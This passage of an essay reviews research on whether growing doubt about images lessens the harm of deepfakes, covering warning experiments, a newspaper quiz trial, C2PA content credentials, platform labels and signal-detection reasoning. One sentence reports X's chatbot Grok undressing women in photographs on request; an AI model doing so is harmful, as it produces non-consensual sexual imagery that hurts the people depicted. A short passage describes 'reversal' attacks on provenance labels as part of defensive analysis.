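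Some evidence suggests that the harm depends on realism. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, Danielle Citron has quoted a survivor who said the body in the images was not hers, but other people thought they were seeing her naked. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not.

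Realism may also explain part of the attraction. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which 27 women and 30 men looked at real pictures of models in swimsuits or lingerie. The researchers presented some of the pictures as artificially generated. Participants said they were more aroused by pictures that seemed more real to them. This is only weak support for Viola and Voto's first premise. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate wants to see that particular person, and may not care that the picture is fake.

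The spread of fakes is less certain to change how people react to photographs. Crippen himself points out that people still react to photographs as if they were seeing the real thing, although digital manipulation is already common. If years of edited photographs have not ended that habit, generated ones may not end it soon. Viewers could also stop accepting photographs as evidence long before the pictures stop affecting them emotionally.

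### How a fake can hurt someone without fooling anyone

Keith Raymond Harris argues that a sexual deepfake can harm someone even if nobody believes it, because viewers may come to associate that person with sex. For example, a voter could know that a sexual video of a candidate is fake and still think of it whenever the candidate speaks about taxes. Cavedon-Taylor agrees with Harris and warns that focusing on what viewers believe may be a mistake. Viola and Voto accept that deepfakes can create such associations, which is one reason they call their optimism qualified.

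Other philosophers describe harms that do not require an association. Adrienne de Ruiter argues that a deepfake can wrong someone before anyone else has seen it, because people have a right to decide how they appear online. She adds that seeing oneself in a sexual deepfake can be distressing. Claire Benn thinks people can object to a pornographic deepfake because it is an image of them, whether or not it deceives anyone. Regina Rini and Leah Cohen point out that a person in an embarrassing deepfake may feel forced to deny it publicly, and so to discuss something they would never have chosen to bring up.

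These arguments are compatible with the claim that belief makes a fake more harmful. Suppose that b is the harm a fake would do through belief if every viewer believed it, p is the share of viewers who do, and a is the harm it does regardless of belief. If there are n such fakes, the total harm is

n × (p × b + a)

If b is 8 and a is 2, a fake that everyone believes does 10 units of harm, and one that only a tenth of viewers believe does 2.8. But if this greater scepticism comes with four times as many fakes, the total harm rises from 10 to 11.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Viola and Voto need to establish both that the harm remaining without belief is small and that the number of fakes won't grow too much.

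### Viewers who have been told that a video is fake

Researchers can estimate how much of a fake video's harm depends on people believing it by telling them it is fake before they watch. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Bristol that did this.

In the first two experiments, 175 and 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some people saw a real video of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with another actor's face. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat, in either a real video or one made with generative AI.

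Before the video, some participants read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Everyone then rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The sensible answer is 0 for someone who knows that a confession is fake and has no other evidence.

In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, compared with −0.29 in the control group. Those who read the warning averaged 0.62, so the warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect.

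The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Warned that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe confession, deepfake | 86% | 47% |
| Bribe confession, real | 90% | 66% |
| Meat confession, deepfake | 88% | 56% |
| Meat confession, real | 83% | 79% |

Only 10% of the control group in the second experiment did so. In the first experiment, 53% of those who saw the deepfake with a warning did, compared with 12% of the control group. People who saw the deepfake in the first experiment also rated Carter's suitability for public office 1.3 points lower than the control group did on the seven-point scale.

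Some of those people did not believe the warning. But Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at participants who saw the deepfake after a warning and agreed that it was fake. About half of them still judged the person guilty because of the video (54% in the first experiment, 45% in the second and 50% in the third).

This seems to be strong evidence that a fake can influence people who disbelieve it, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the group who agreed that the video was fake apparently included people who answered only "maybe yes". Suppose someone is 70% sure that a confession is fake. If it is real, Carter is guilty, and if it is fake, they have no idea whether he is. They should then be about 65% sure of his guilt:

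0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

Someone who thinks the video is probably fake, but isn't certain, would reasonably answer that Carter may be guilty. Their answer would reflect their remaining belief in the video, so it wouldn't show that a video can do harm even when people don't believe it at all. Researchers could check this by looking only at people who were certain that the video was fake.

The other weakness is that John Carter did not exist. Participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, just as someone watching a film does not conclude that the murderer is innocent because an actor played him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

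### A fake witness

In a larger study, the accused person did not appear in the fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she had recognised the driver as a local politician, Christian Whittaker. A control group saw no video.

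Some viewers first read a warning that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its claims were therefore probably untrue. They rated Whittaker's guilt lower than unwarned viewers did, but still higher than the control group did. In the second experiment, some viewers were also told that the supposed witness was a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this description removed only about half of the effect the video had when there was no warning and the witness seemed respectable.

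The warning left open that the accusation might be true, so viewers who read it had a reason to remain somewhat suspicious of Whittaker. Spearing and colleagues suggest another explanation. Somebody had caused the accident, and only the deepfake named a culprit. People dislike leaving an event unexplained, so viewers may have held on to a doubtful explanation for lack of a better one. If so, a false accusation may be easier to dispel when investigators can also say what really happened. This explanation would not apply to a sexual deepfake, which leaves viewers with nothing to explain once they know it is fake.

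Forgetting the labels is probably not why viewers keep relying on fakes. In an experiment described in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, people who watched labelled real and deepfake videos of Joe Biden correctly recalled the source of 93.8% of the deepfake statements and 84.2% of the real ones. But *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes experiments by Thorson, who found that misinformation can change people's political attitudes even when they recognise that it is false. Thorson calls this lasting effect a "belief echo".

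### Damage to real politicians

Michael Hameleers and colleagues avoided the problem of fictional characters by testing deepfakes of two real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in 2021.

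Americans watched either a genuine address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Dutch participants watched either a genuine address or a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that. Some read tips on spotting false news before the video, and others read a fact-check immediately afterwards that rebutted its claims point by point.

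Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, but still thought less of the politicians after seeing them. Opinions fell most among supporters, since people who disliked the politicians already had little respect for them. The Pelosi deepfake lowered Americans' opinion of her but did not make them more sympathetic to the riot.

The fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the deepfakes but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and the tips had almost no effect. But most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week. For a politician facing a single fake, waiting might work better than a correction, unless the fake appears just before an election.

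*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found the implausible deepfakes less credible, but these did more damage to the politician's standing.

A fake that fewer people believe can do more harm to a politician's reputation even if it affects only those who believe it, so greater harm from a less credible fake doesn't show that belief hardly matters. Suppose half of viewers believe a plausible fake, and each of those believers lowers their opinion of the politician by 1 point. The average loss across all viewers is 0.5 points. If only a fifth of viewers believe an outrageous fake, but each of those believers lowers their opinion by 4 points, the average loss is 0.8 points.

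The failed fact-checks are better evidence for Harris, because they lowered belief without reducing the damage. But viewers already doubted the deepfakes, so the fact-checks may have lowered belief too little to noticeably affect reputations. Petrova gives no figures for the size of either effect. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks did reduce the damage from fake scandal videos. The results may differ because viewers found those scandals easier to believe than a speech by Pelosi supporting the rioters, so the fact-checks had more to correct.

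The damage may last longer outside an experiment, where people can see the same fake many times. Seeing the Pelosi deepfake twice harmed her reputation more than seeing it once, though it did not make the video more believable. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), however, reports that people who had come across a deepfake of Kim Kardashian before were more likely to believe its claim that she manipulates people online for money. Viola and Voto expect people to become less sensitive as they get used to deepfakes in general, but getting used to a particular deepfake can apparently have the opposite effect.

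### What victims report

None of these experiments used sexual deepfakes, which are the subject of Viola and Voto's argument. Making one of a real person to measure the harm would be hard to justify, so the evidence comes mostly from victims' own accounts. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, victims describe lasting effects on their emotional wellbeing, reputation, safety, employment and sense of identity. Their distress often came from worrying whether people would believe them and from having to show that the images were artificial.

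General scepticism could relieve the second kind of distress, because a victim would not have to prove that a sexual image was fake if everyone already assumed it was. But the same accounts describe not knowing whether an image is real as part of the harm, and a more sceptical public might just be unsure about more images. Victims benefit most if viewers conclude that the image is fake.

To test Viola and Voto's prediction directly, researchers would have to ask victims about similar images over several years and see whether the harm fell as the public became more familiar with deepfakes. No such study seems to exist. The prediction is about the long run, so it could still turn out to be right, but victims' accounts currently give no reason to rely on it.

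Perpetrators also show little sign of losing interest. In early 2026, users of X were still asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it did. This does not refute the prediction either, because such tools have made the images much easier to produce, so demand could be falling even as the number of images rises.

Many perpetrators of sexual deepfake abuse may not need anyone to believe the images. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* summarises research in which some American adults said they had shared intimate images without consent for fun with a friend, or "for the upvotes". Most of this research concerns real images, but someone who wants approval from an online group can get it with a picture that everyone there knows is fake. Other studies in the paper's summary found that perpetrators and bystanders consider sexual abuse less serious when it happens online. If people also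 think that a fake picture is not really abuse, greater awareness of deepfakes could make them more willing to create one.

### Denying a real intimate image

Doubt might also help some people when the images are real. A woman whose former partner posts real intimate photographs of her could say that they are fake, which becomes more plausible as sexual deepfakes become more common. If nine out of ten such images were fake, a viewer who could not tell real from fake should be only 10% sure that hers were real. She would be using the same tactic as a politician who falsely denies a bribe, but with a much better reason, because the public has no right to see the photographs.

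The Bristol experiments offer a rough test of how well this might work, because some participants saw a real confession with a false warning that it was a deepfake. The warning lowered the average rating of John Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.29, but two-thirds of those who read it still judged him guilty because of the video. For the influencer, the rating fell from 2.00 to 1.56, a drop that could have been due to chance. Participants apparently thought the warning came from the social media platform, so a denial from the person in the video might persuade even fewer people.

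Viewers may be more willing to accept a denial about an intimate photograph than about a confession, particularly if they sympathise with the person. But even a successful denial would have drawbacks. The woman would have to lie, and she could not easily accuse her former partner of leaking real photographs while insisting that they were fake. Strangers would still be looking at her body, even if they believed the photographs were fake.

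## Whether doubt sends people to more reliable sources

People who stop believing the clips in their feeds may turn to news organisations that check their material. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies journalism at Northwestern University, wrote in Columbia Journalism Review in 2018 that fake videos could be what "drives the public back into the arms of mainstream news organizations". Newsrooms would first have to train staff in forensics and publish their procedures for checking.

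The economist Filipe Campante had a similar hunch while reading about fake news before the 2024 American election. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he reasoned that trustworthiness becomes valuable if it becomes scarce. He and three colleagues modeled the idea and tested it at a German newspaper.

### How a newspaper can lose trust and gain readers

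*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) treats each news source as a noisy signal of what happened. Noise here means variance, or how widely a source's reports scatter around the truth. Readers want accurate information, so demand for a source falls as its noise rises. Fakes raise the noise of an ordinary source by Δ. A careful outlet catches some fakes, so its noise rises by only α × Δ, where α is between 0 and 1.

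In an invented example, a newspaper starts with a noise of 1 and a free social media feed with a noise of 4. Fakes then add 2 to the newspaper's noise and 6 to the feed's, so α is one-third. The reader treats the price of a newspaper subscription as equal to 5 units of noise, and chooses the source with the lower total of noise and price.

| | Newspaper | Free feed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise before fakes | 1 | 4 |
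| Noise plus price before fakes | 6 | 4 |
| Noise after fakes | 3 | 10 |
| Noise plus price after fakes | 8 | 10 |

The reader switches from the feed to the newspaper after the fakes arrive, even though the newspaper has become three times as noisy. A survey would show trust in the newspaper falling while its sales rose.

The outcome also depends on whether the reader would rather ignore the news altogether. Suppose this reader would do so rather than accept a total above 12. If fakes add 24 to the feed and 8 to the newspaper, the totals rise to 28 and 14, and the reader gives up on both. So a moderate number of fakes could help good newspapers, but a very large number could hurt them unless they got better at catching fakes.

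The model also depends on readers knowing which outlets are careful. Someone who trusts a favourite YouTuber more than any newspaper will, by the same reasoning, turn to the YouTuber.

### The quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, it invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up to take a short quiz. The researchers randomly split the 17,199 people who took it into two groups.

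One group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated image, and had to say whether the left, the right, both or neither came from AI. The other group saw real pictures and had to say which countries they showed. Both groups took a quiz from the newspaper, but only the first experienced how hard it is to spot fakes.

People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, little better than picking one of the four options at random. More than a third got all three pairs wrong, and about 2% got all three right. The other group got 88% of the answers right.

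The AI quiz raised people's concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in news outlets and platforms by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, less than the 0.1 that Campante and colleagues estimated in 2025. Even trust in the newspaper that ran the quiz fell slightly, from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. The researchers could follow the browsing of about 6,000 participants, and those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more visits over the next three days than those who had taken the other quiz, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days. The increase was clear only for the first five days and then shrank.

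The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, the share of people who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI quiz group (with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 2.1 points), so about a third fewer had cancelled. Each group had roughly 3,000 people, so the difference was about 35 subscribers. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping subscribers at this rate would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

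The study also ruled out other explanations for the extra visits. They did not come from people returning for more quizzes or from links on social media, and readers did not click on more articles about AI. People who found the geography quiz hard behaved like those who found it easy, so a difficult quiz alone does not seem to send people to a newspaper.

It is less clear that the model explains why readers behaved this way. If the alternatives were getting worse faster than the newspaper, trust in them should have fallen further. Trust in the tabloid *Bild* and in Instagram fell by more points than trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but trust in TikTok fell by about as much as trust in the newspaper, perhaps because readers already trusted TikTok so little. All of these changes were tiny. The quiz also didn't change how much people said, on average, they would pay for the newspaper.

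Visits rose by about 0.12 a day among readers who found the AI quiz hard, compared with 0.02 among those who did not. Price (2025) adds in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, a report on the 2025 results, that readers who struggled did not lose confidence in the newspaper and were willing to pay 3.5% more for it. This fits the idea that people look for help when they discover they need it. But the researchers did not choose who would find the quiz hard, so these readers may have differed from the others in some other way.

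### Loyal readers and everyone else

About 94% of the people who took the quiz already subscribed to the newspaper, so the experiment is good evidence that doubt can help a respected newspaper keep its readers. It is much weaker evidence for Diakopoulos's prediction that doubt would bring back people who get their news from TikTok.

The readers who visited least, about once every three days, did not increase their visits. Heavy readers, who averaged more than 11 visits a day, added about one visit every four days. The quiz had worried both groups equally.

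This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems. The increase among heavy readers was only about 2%. The margin of error for light readers was around 20% of their usual visits, so a 2% increase among them would have been undetectable. Still, light readers visited so rarely that even a 20% increase would have meant only one more visit a fortnight.

The experiment also did not track whether readers spent less time on unreliable sources. Someone could have read an extra article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and watched as many dubious clips as before.

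A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no lasting effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect on concern close to the original 0.31. The worry apparently wears off, as the effects of warnings have in other experiments. The subscriptions may have lasted longer because a subscriber who decides not to cancel in March may not think about it again for months. People in the follow-up rated their trust in the newspaper at an average of 2.997 out of 3, so they were far from typical of the public.

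The same researchers have since run a much larger trial with the newspaper. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), its entry in a registry of economics experiments, describes a plan to divide about 150,000 subscribers, up from 100,000 originally, into three groups. The newspaper would email one group an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, send another a link to an unrelated story, and send the third nothing. According to the entry, the trial ran in September and October 2025 and is complete, but no results are given. The results would show more precisely whether teaching people about fakes makes them read more, though again only among subscribers.

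### When readers doubt a good outlet's pictures

A reliable outlet gains little from doubt about other people's pictures if readers doubt its own as well. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,870 British adults. Everyone read the same article from *The Conversation*, a respected outlet that publishes work by academics, about protests in California. Some saw the original news agency photograph, and others saw a closely matched image made with DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line giving the picture's source.

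Participants then said whether they wanted the outlet's weekly newsletter. The researchers asked whether the picture was AI-generated only after that, and gave no "not sure" option.

| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 43% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 46% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 52% | 37.2% |

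Overall, the type of picture made no clear difference to how many people wanted the newsletter. But among people who were wrong about where their picture came from, those who saw the AI image were about 10 percentage points more likely to want it than those who saw the photograph. Among people who were right, those who saw the AI image were about 10 points less likely to want it.

Adena and colleagues found that people who believed their picture was real were keener on the newsletter, whether they had seen the photograph or the AI image. Among people who held the same belief, which picture they had seen made no systematic difference. People who mistook the AI image for a real one were therefore keener than people who mistook the photograph for AI, but this doesn't show that AI pictures attract readers when nobody notices them.

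Believing that a picture is fake may therefore put readers off an outlet, even when the picture is genuine. But people who disliked the article may also have been readier to call its picture fake. The labels are a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. Labelling the AI image led more people to think it was AI-generated, and the researchers estimate that this extra suspicion lowered ratings of the outlet's quality. Their estimate for newsletter demand was too uncertain to show whether suspicion affected it.

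The most worrying result for the hopeful prediction is that 47% of the people who saw a real photograph from a respected outlet called it AI-generated. Adding the photographer's name and agency reduced this only to 43%. Having to answer yes or no probably raised both figures, but good outlets clearly need a better way to show that their pictures are real.

### How a camera can sign a picture

Adam Mosseri's proposal that cameras should cryptographically sign their images is one such way. The main standard for doing this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects led by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phone can also sign pictures, according to Glyn Dewis' *Content Credentials*. In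 outline, signing works like this:

1. The camera takes a picture and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture.
2. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, which can also include the time, the place and the device.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate lets other people check the signature without knowing the key.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed record of each change.
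5. The viewer's software checks the signatures and recalculates the hash. If someone has secretly changed the picture or the record, they no longer match.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but not that the picture is true. A signing camera could photograph a generated image on a screen and produce a valid signature. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) accept that viewers still have to decide how far they trust the signer. Signing therefore helps a trusted outlet prove that a picture came from it, but gives viewers little reason to believe a signer they have never heard of.

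The protection also has gaps. The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected, and software cannot detect changes to those parts (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). Young and colleagues warn that an ordinary camera without an internet connection cannot provide high confidence unless it keeps its key in specially secured hardware.

The report also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. For example, someone might use AI to retouch a patch of sky in a genuine photograph of a massacre, so that viewers see an AI label and dismiss the whole picture. It recommends showing viewers which part of an image was edited, which would make this trick less effective.

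### How many pictures carry a signature

Very few pictures online have these credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news organisations, checks images from news websites around the world. By July 2026, it had found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Two of those 15 failed the check, one because its certificate had expired and the other because something, probably a website's software, had changed the file after signing.

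Of the 15 signatures, six came from OpenAI, four from the council itself, three from Adobe and two from the design company Canva. None came from a camera maker, so a reader who found credentials on a news picture in this sample was more likely to learn that it came from an AI company than from a camera.

This fits a complaint in PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) that the companies behind the standard had concentrated on marking AI images and neglected real photographs. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which campaigns for the standard, is more optimistic. It describes the beginning of a shift from products merely supporting credentials to people relying on them. The council's figures show no sign of that shift on news websites.

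Even signed pictures often lose their credentials before they reach the viewer, because screenshots and many platforms remove them. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), researchers uploaded 17 AI-generated files to each of Instagram, TikTok and X, and eight to YouTube. Most of the files carried signals that software could read, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads as AI. Instagram labelled 14 of its 17, and X only seven. When the researchers downloaded the files, most of the original signals were gone, although some that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could detect remained.

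European rules may improve this. A draft code of practice encourages AI companies to record which system made a file and when, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). The European Commission's election guidelines also recommend that a label stay with a post when users share it on the same platform. That would not help when someone saves a clip from TikTok and posts it on X.

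### What credentials and labels do to trust

Readers seem to like credentials on real photographs. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Some previews had only a small credentials logo under the picture, while others listed details such as the photographer, the date and any edits. People found pictures with credentials more credible and said they trusted the news source more.

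The experiment included no fakes, so it can't show whether credentials help people tell real pictures from fake ones. The researchers also filled some gaps in the records with invented details and used the same placeholder text to describe edits. Seeing the credentials therefore raised trust without any real check behind them, and someone who faked the logo might get the same benefit.

In an earlier study, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 595 social media users saw provenance information in a simulated feed. It lowered their trust in deceptive pictures and videos, but in some circumstances it also lowered their trust in honest ones.

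*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites research in which detailed notes on how a news organisation had used AI made readers check sources more but trust the organisation less. Fewer of them subscribed, although readers had said they preferred detailed notes. A careful outlet that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose readers to a less careful one that does not.

There is more evidence that labelling some images increases trust in the rest. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. The labels made people less likely to think the events in those images had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made people more likely to believe the unlabelled images, though this effect was about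 a fifth as large.

People are partly right to treat a missing label as a sign that an image is real. If platforms carried 100 real images and 100 generated ones, and labelled 61% of the generated ones, as in the audit, 39 of the 139 unlabelled images would be generated. An unlabelled image would then have a 28% chance of being generated, down from 50% without labelling. But platforms may miss more of the fakes that matter. LeeYouk reports that platforms in the same audit labelled only 33% of a set of deepfakes identified by experts. At that rate, an unlabelled image would have a 40% chance of being generated. A missing label is weak evidence that an image is real, and viewers could easily give it too much weight.

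It also isn't evidence that the claim attached to the image is true. In the experiment reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labels raised the share of false claims with AI images that people correctly rejected only from about 82% to 85%. Because people also relied on labels when judging true claims and ordinary photographs, they became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones (their average d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without).

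### Who loses when trust moves to known names

Credentials and reputations both favour sources that people already know. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) predicts that provenance will raise confidence in verified material while the rest of the internet remains "noisy". It suggests starting with official announcements, widely read news, election information and court evidence. This order is sensible, but it helps governments and large newsrooms first.

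New outlets could be among the losers. In the example of the newspaper and the feed, suppose a new outlet charges the same price as the newspaper and is just as accurate and careful. Before the fakes, both have a noise of 1, so the reader has no reason to prefer either. Fakes then add 2 to each, but the reader doesn't know how careful the new outlet is and thinks it equally likely that fakes have added 2 or the full 6. On average, the reader expects a noise of 5 from the new outlet and 3 from the newspaper. That brings the new outlet's total to 10, no better than the free feed's.

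Before the fakes, the new outlet could have competed with the newspaper as an equal. Now it would have to charge less until readers learned how good it was, while spending just as much to check its material. In an extension of their model, Campante and colleagues find that trustworthy outlets can charge higher prices and still sell more as misinformation grows. This encourages investment in careful reporting, but readers who can't afford the higher prices may have to rely on their social media feeds.

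The blog post *When deepfakes are everywhere* raises the same concern as Rini, that disadvantaged groups will lose the most. It also argues against official lists of approved sources, on the grounds that it is unclear who could reliably keep such a list and what would stop them from treating facts they disliked as disinformation.

Unknown witnesses face a similar problem, which could get worse as more cameras sign their recordings. Suppose there are 100 genuine recordings and 100 equally convincing fakes, and that no fake carries a camera's signature. If only one genuine recording is signed, an unsigned recording still has about a 50% chance of being genuine. If 90 are signed, only 10 of the 110 unsigned recordings are genuine, so the chance falls to 9%. Viewers would then be right to doubt unsigned footage, including genuine footage from a witness whose old phone can't sign it. Young and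 colleagues see this danger and call for research on how to stop people from discrediting genuine recordings that lack credentials.

Some witnesses have good reasons not to attach signed credentials to their recordings. Credentials can include a recording's exact location and details about who made it, according to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. Someone who films soldiers shooting at a crowd may have to either risk being identified or share a file that fewer people will believe.

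A witness can avoid that choice by giving the file to a newsroom in confidence, but the file then carries the newsroom's signature instead of the witness's. New outlets can also publish their evidence and explain each step of their checks. Diakopoulos cited Bellingcat, then only four years old, as an example of an organisation with rigorous methods for doing this. But following such an explanation takes a reader much longer than recognising a famous name.

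## When more scepticism does more good than harm

Scepticism keeps some viewers from falling for fakes, but it hurts witnesses when people don't believe their genuine footage. Whether people should become more sceptical of images therefore depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The case for trusting images less

Some people welcome the new doubt because they think viewers trusted pictures too much long before anyone could generate them. In *When deepfakes are everywhere*, the technologist Ben Werdmuller points out that leaders and celebrities have long controlled what cameras could show. Franklin Roosevelt used a wheelchair, and the Secret Service would rip the film out of the camera of anyone who photographed him in it. The pictures newspapers printed of him could all have been authentic and still have hidden his disability, so a perfect AI detector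 would not have helped their readers.

Real video can also mislead by leaving things out. In early 2019, journalists and commentators on Twitter quickly spread an edited clip of a confrontation involving pupils from Covington, an American school, and then had to revise what they had said about it. A column in The Spectator the next month described a "small silver lining" to deepfakes, which was that people who knew any clip could be fake might finally check before sharing.

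How much good extra scepticism does depends on what people check. People who ask only whether AI made a clip will still accept real footage with a false description. Asking who filmed it, when, and what happened before the camera started gives some protection against both fakes and misleading real footage.

Werdmuller was replying to a reader, Ryan Barrett, who wondered whether the 200 years or so in which people could use recordings as proof had been "a brief, glorious aberration". Before photography, courts and war reporters relied on witnesses and documents. Werdmuller recommends similar methods now, such as looking for independent eyewitnesses and separately recorded evidence. He also notes that courts came to rely on bite marks and hair comparisons, which turned out to have little scientific basis, so people can trust a kind of evidence too much for a long time without noticing.

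This history shows that people can settle facts without recordings, but not that they settled them well. Rini's doubts about whether people can return to the old methods still apply. The arguments for scepticism are also better reasons to ask more questions about images than to believe fewer of them, since viewers who grow more doubtful without getting better at telling real images from fake ones will disbelieve more real images too.

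### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Signal detection theory offers a rule for when to believe an image. The viewer should accept it if

P(look | real) ÷ P(look | fake) > [P(fake) ÷ P(real)] × (A ÷ R)

The left side is how many times more likely the image is to look the way it does if it is real than if it is fake. The right side contains the odds that an image of this kind is fake, before the viewer examines it, and the relative harm of the two mistakes. A is the harm from believing a fake, and R is the harm from rejecting a real image.

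The rule comes from comparing the average harm from each choice. Believing the image causes harm A if it is fake, and rejecting it causes harm R if it is real. The viewer should therefore believe it when the chance that it is fake, multiplied by A, is less than the chance that it is real, multiplied by R.

Suppose an image is three times as likely to look this way if it is real as if it is fake, and believing a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real image. If 5% of such images are fake, the odds of a fake are 5 to 95. Ten times those odds is about 0.5, which is less than three, so the viewer should believe the image. If half are fake, ten times the odds is 10, which is more than three, so the viewer should reject the same image.

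How much worse it is to believe a fake than to doubt something real depends on what the person will do next. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone and persuaded an employee of a British energy company to transfer $243,000. Suppose calling the executive back would have cost $100 worth of time. Believing a fake call would then have been 2,430 times as costly as doubting a real one, so the employee should have paid without checking only if the chance of fraud was below about 1 in 2,400.

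Scepticism does more harm than good when the video is a neighbour's, showing a flood coming down the valley. Someone who wrongly rejects it may drown, which is far worse than wasting an hour walking to higher ground because of a fake. A person can therefore sensibly doubt a voice asking for money and believe a much less convincing video of a flood.

### What a stricter viewer gains and loses

Suppose a viewer believes 90% of the real images they see and 40% of the fakes, then becomes stricter and believes 70% of the real images and 15% of the fakes. The viewer's ability to tell real from fake hardly changes (d′ goes from 1.53 to 1.56), so nearly all of the difference comes from being more doubtful of images in general.

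If 50 of the images are fake, the stricter viewer believes about 8 fakes instead of 20, but rejects 285 real images instead of 95. Believing about 12 fewer fakes is worth rejecting 190 more real images only if believing a fake is at least about 15 times as bad as rejecting a real image. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of fakes.

| Fakes among 1,000 images | Fakes the viewer stops believing | Real images the viewer starts rejecting | How many times worse believing a fake must be |
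|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 198 | 79 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 190 | 15 |
| 110 | 27.5 | 178 | 6.5 |
| 250 | 62.5 | 150 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 125 | 100 | 0.8 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, becoming stricter helps this viewer only when more than about 44% of the images are fake.

Viewers who start out more trusting have more to gain from scepticism. Someone who could tell real images from fakes as well as the first viewer, but believed 99% of real images, would believe about 79% of fakes. If 50 of the 1,000 images were fake and this person became as strict as the first viewer was to begin with, they would stop believing about 19 fakes and start rejecting about 86 real images. That is worthwhile if believing a fake is more than about 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a real image. A little doubt therefore helps someone who believes almost everything, but with each further increase in doubt, they reject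 more real images for every fake they avoid.

This supports the view that people used to trust images too much, but only if they believed nearly everything. In the quizzes described earlier, viewers already rejected between a fifth and two-fifths of real items. If they are about as sceptical in daily life, they have already passed the point where becoming more sceptical does the least harm.

### Why believing true reports may matter more

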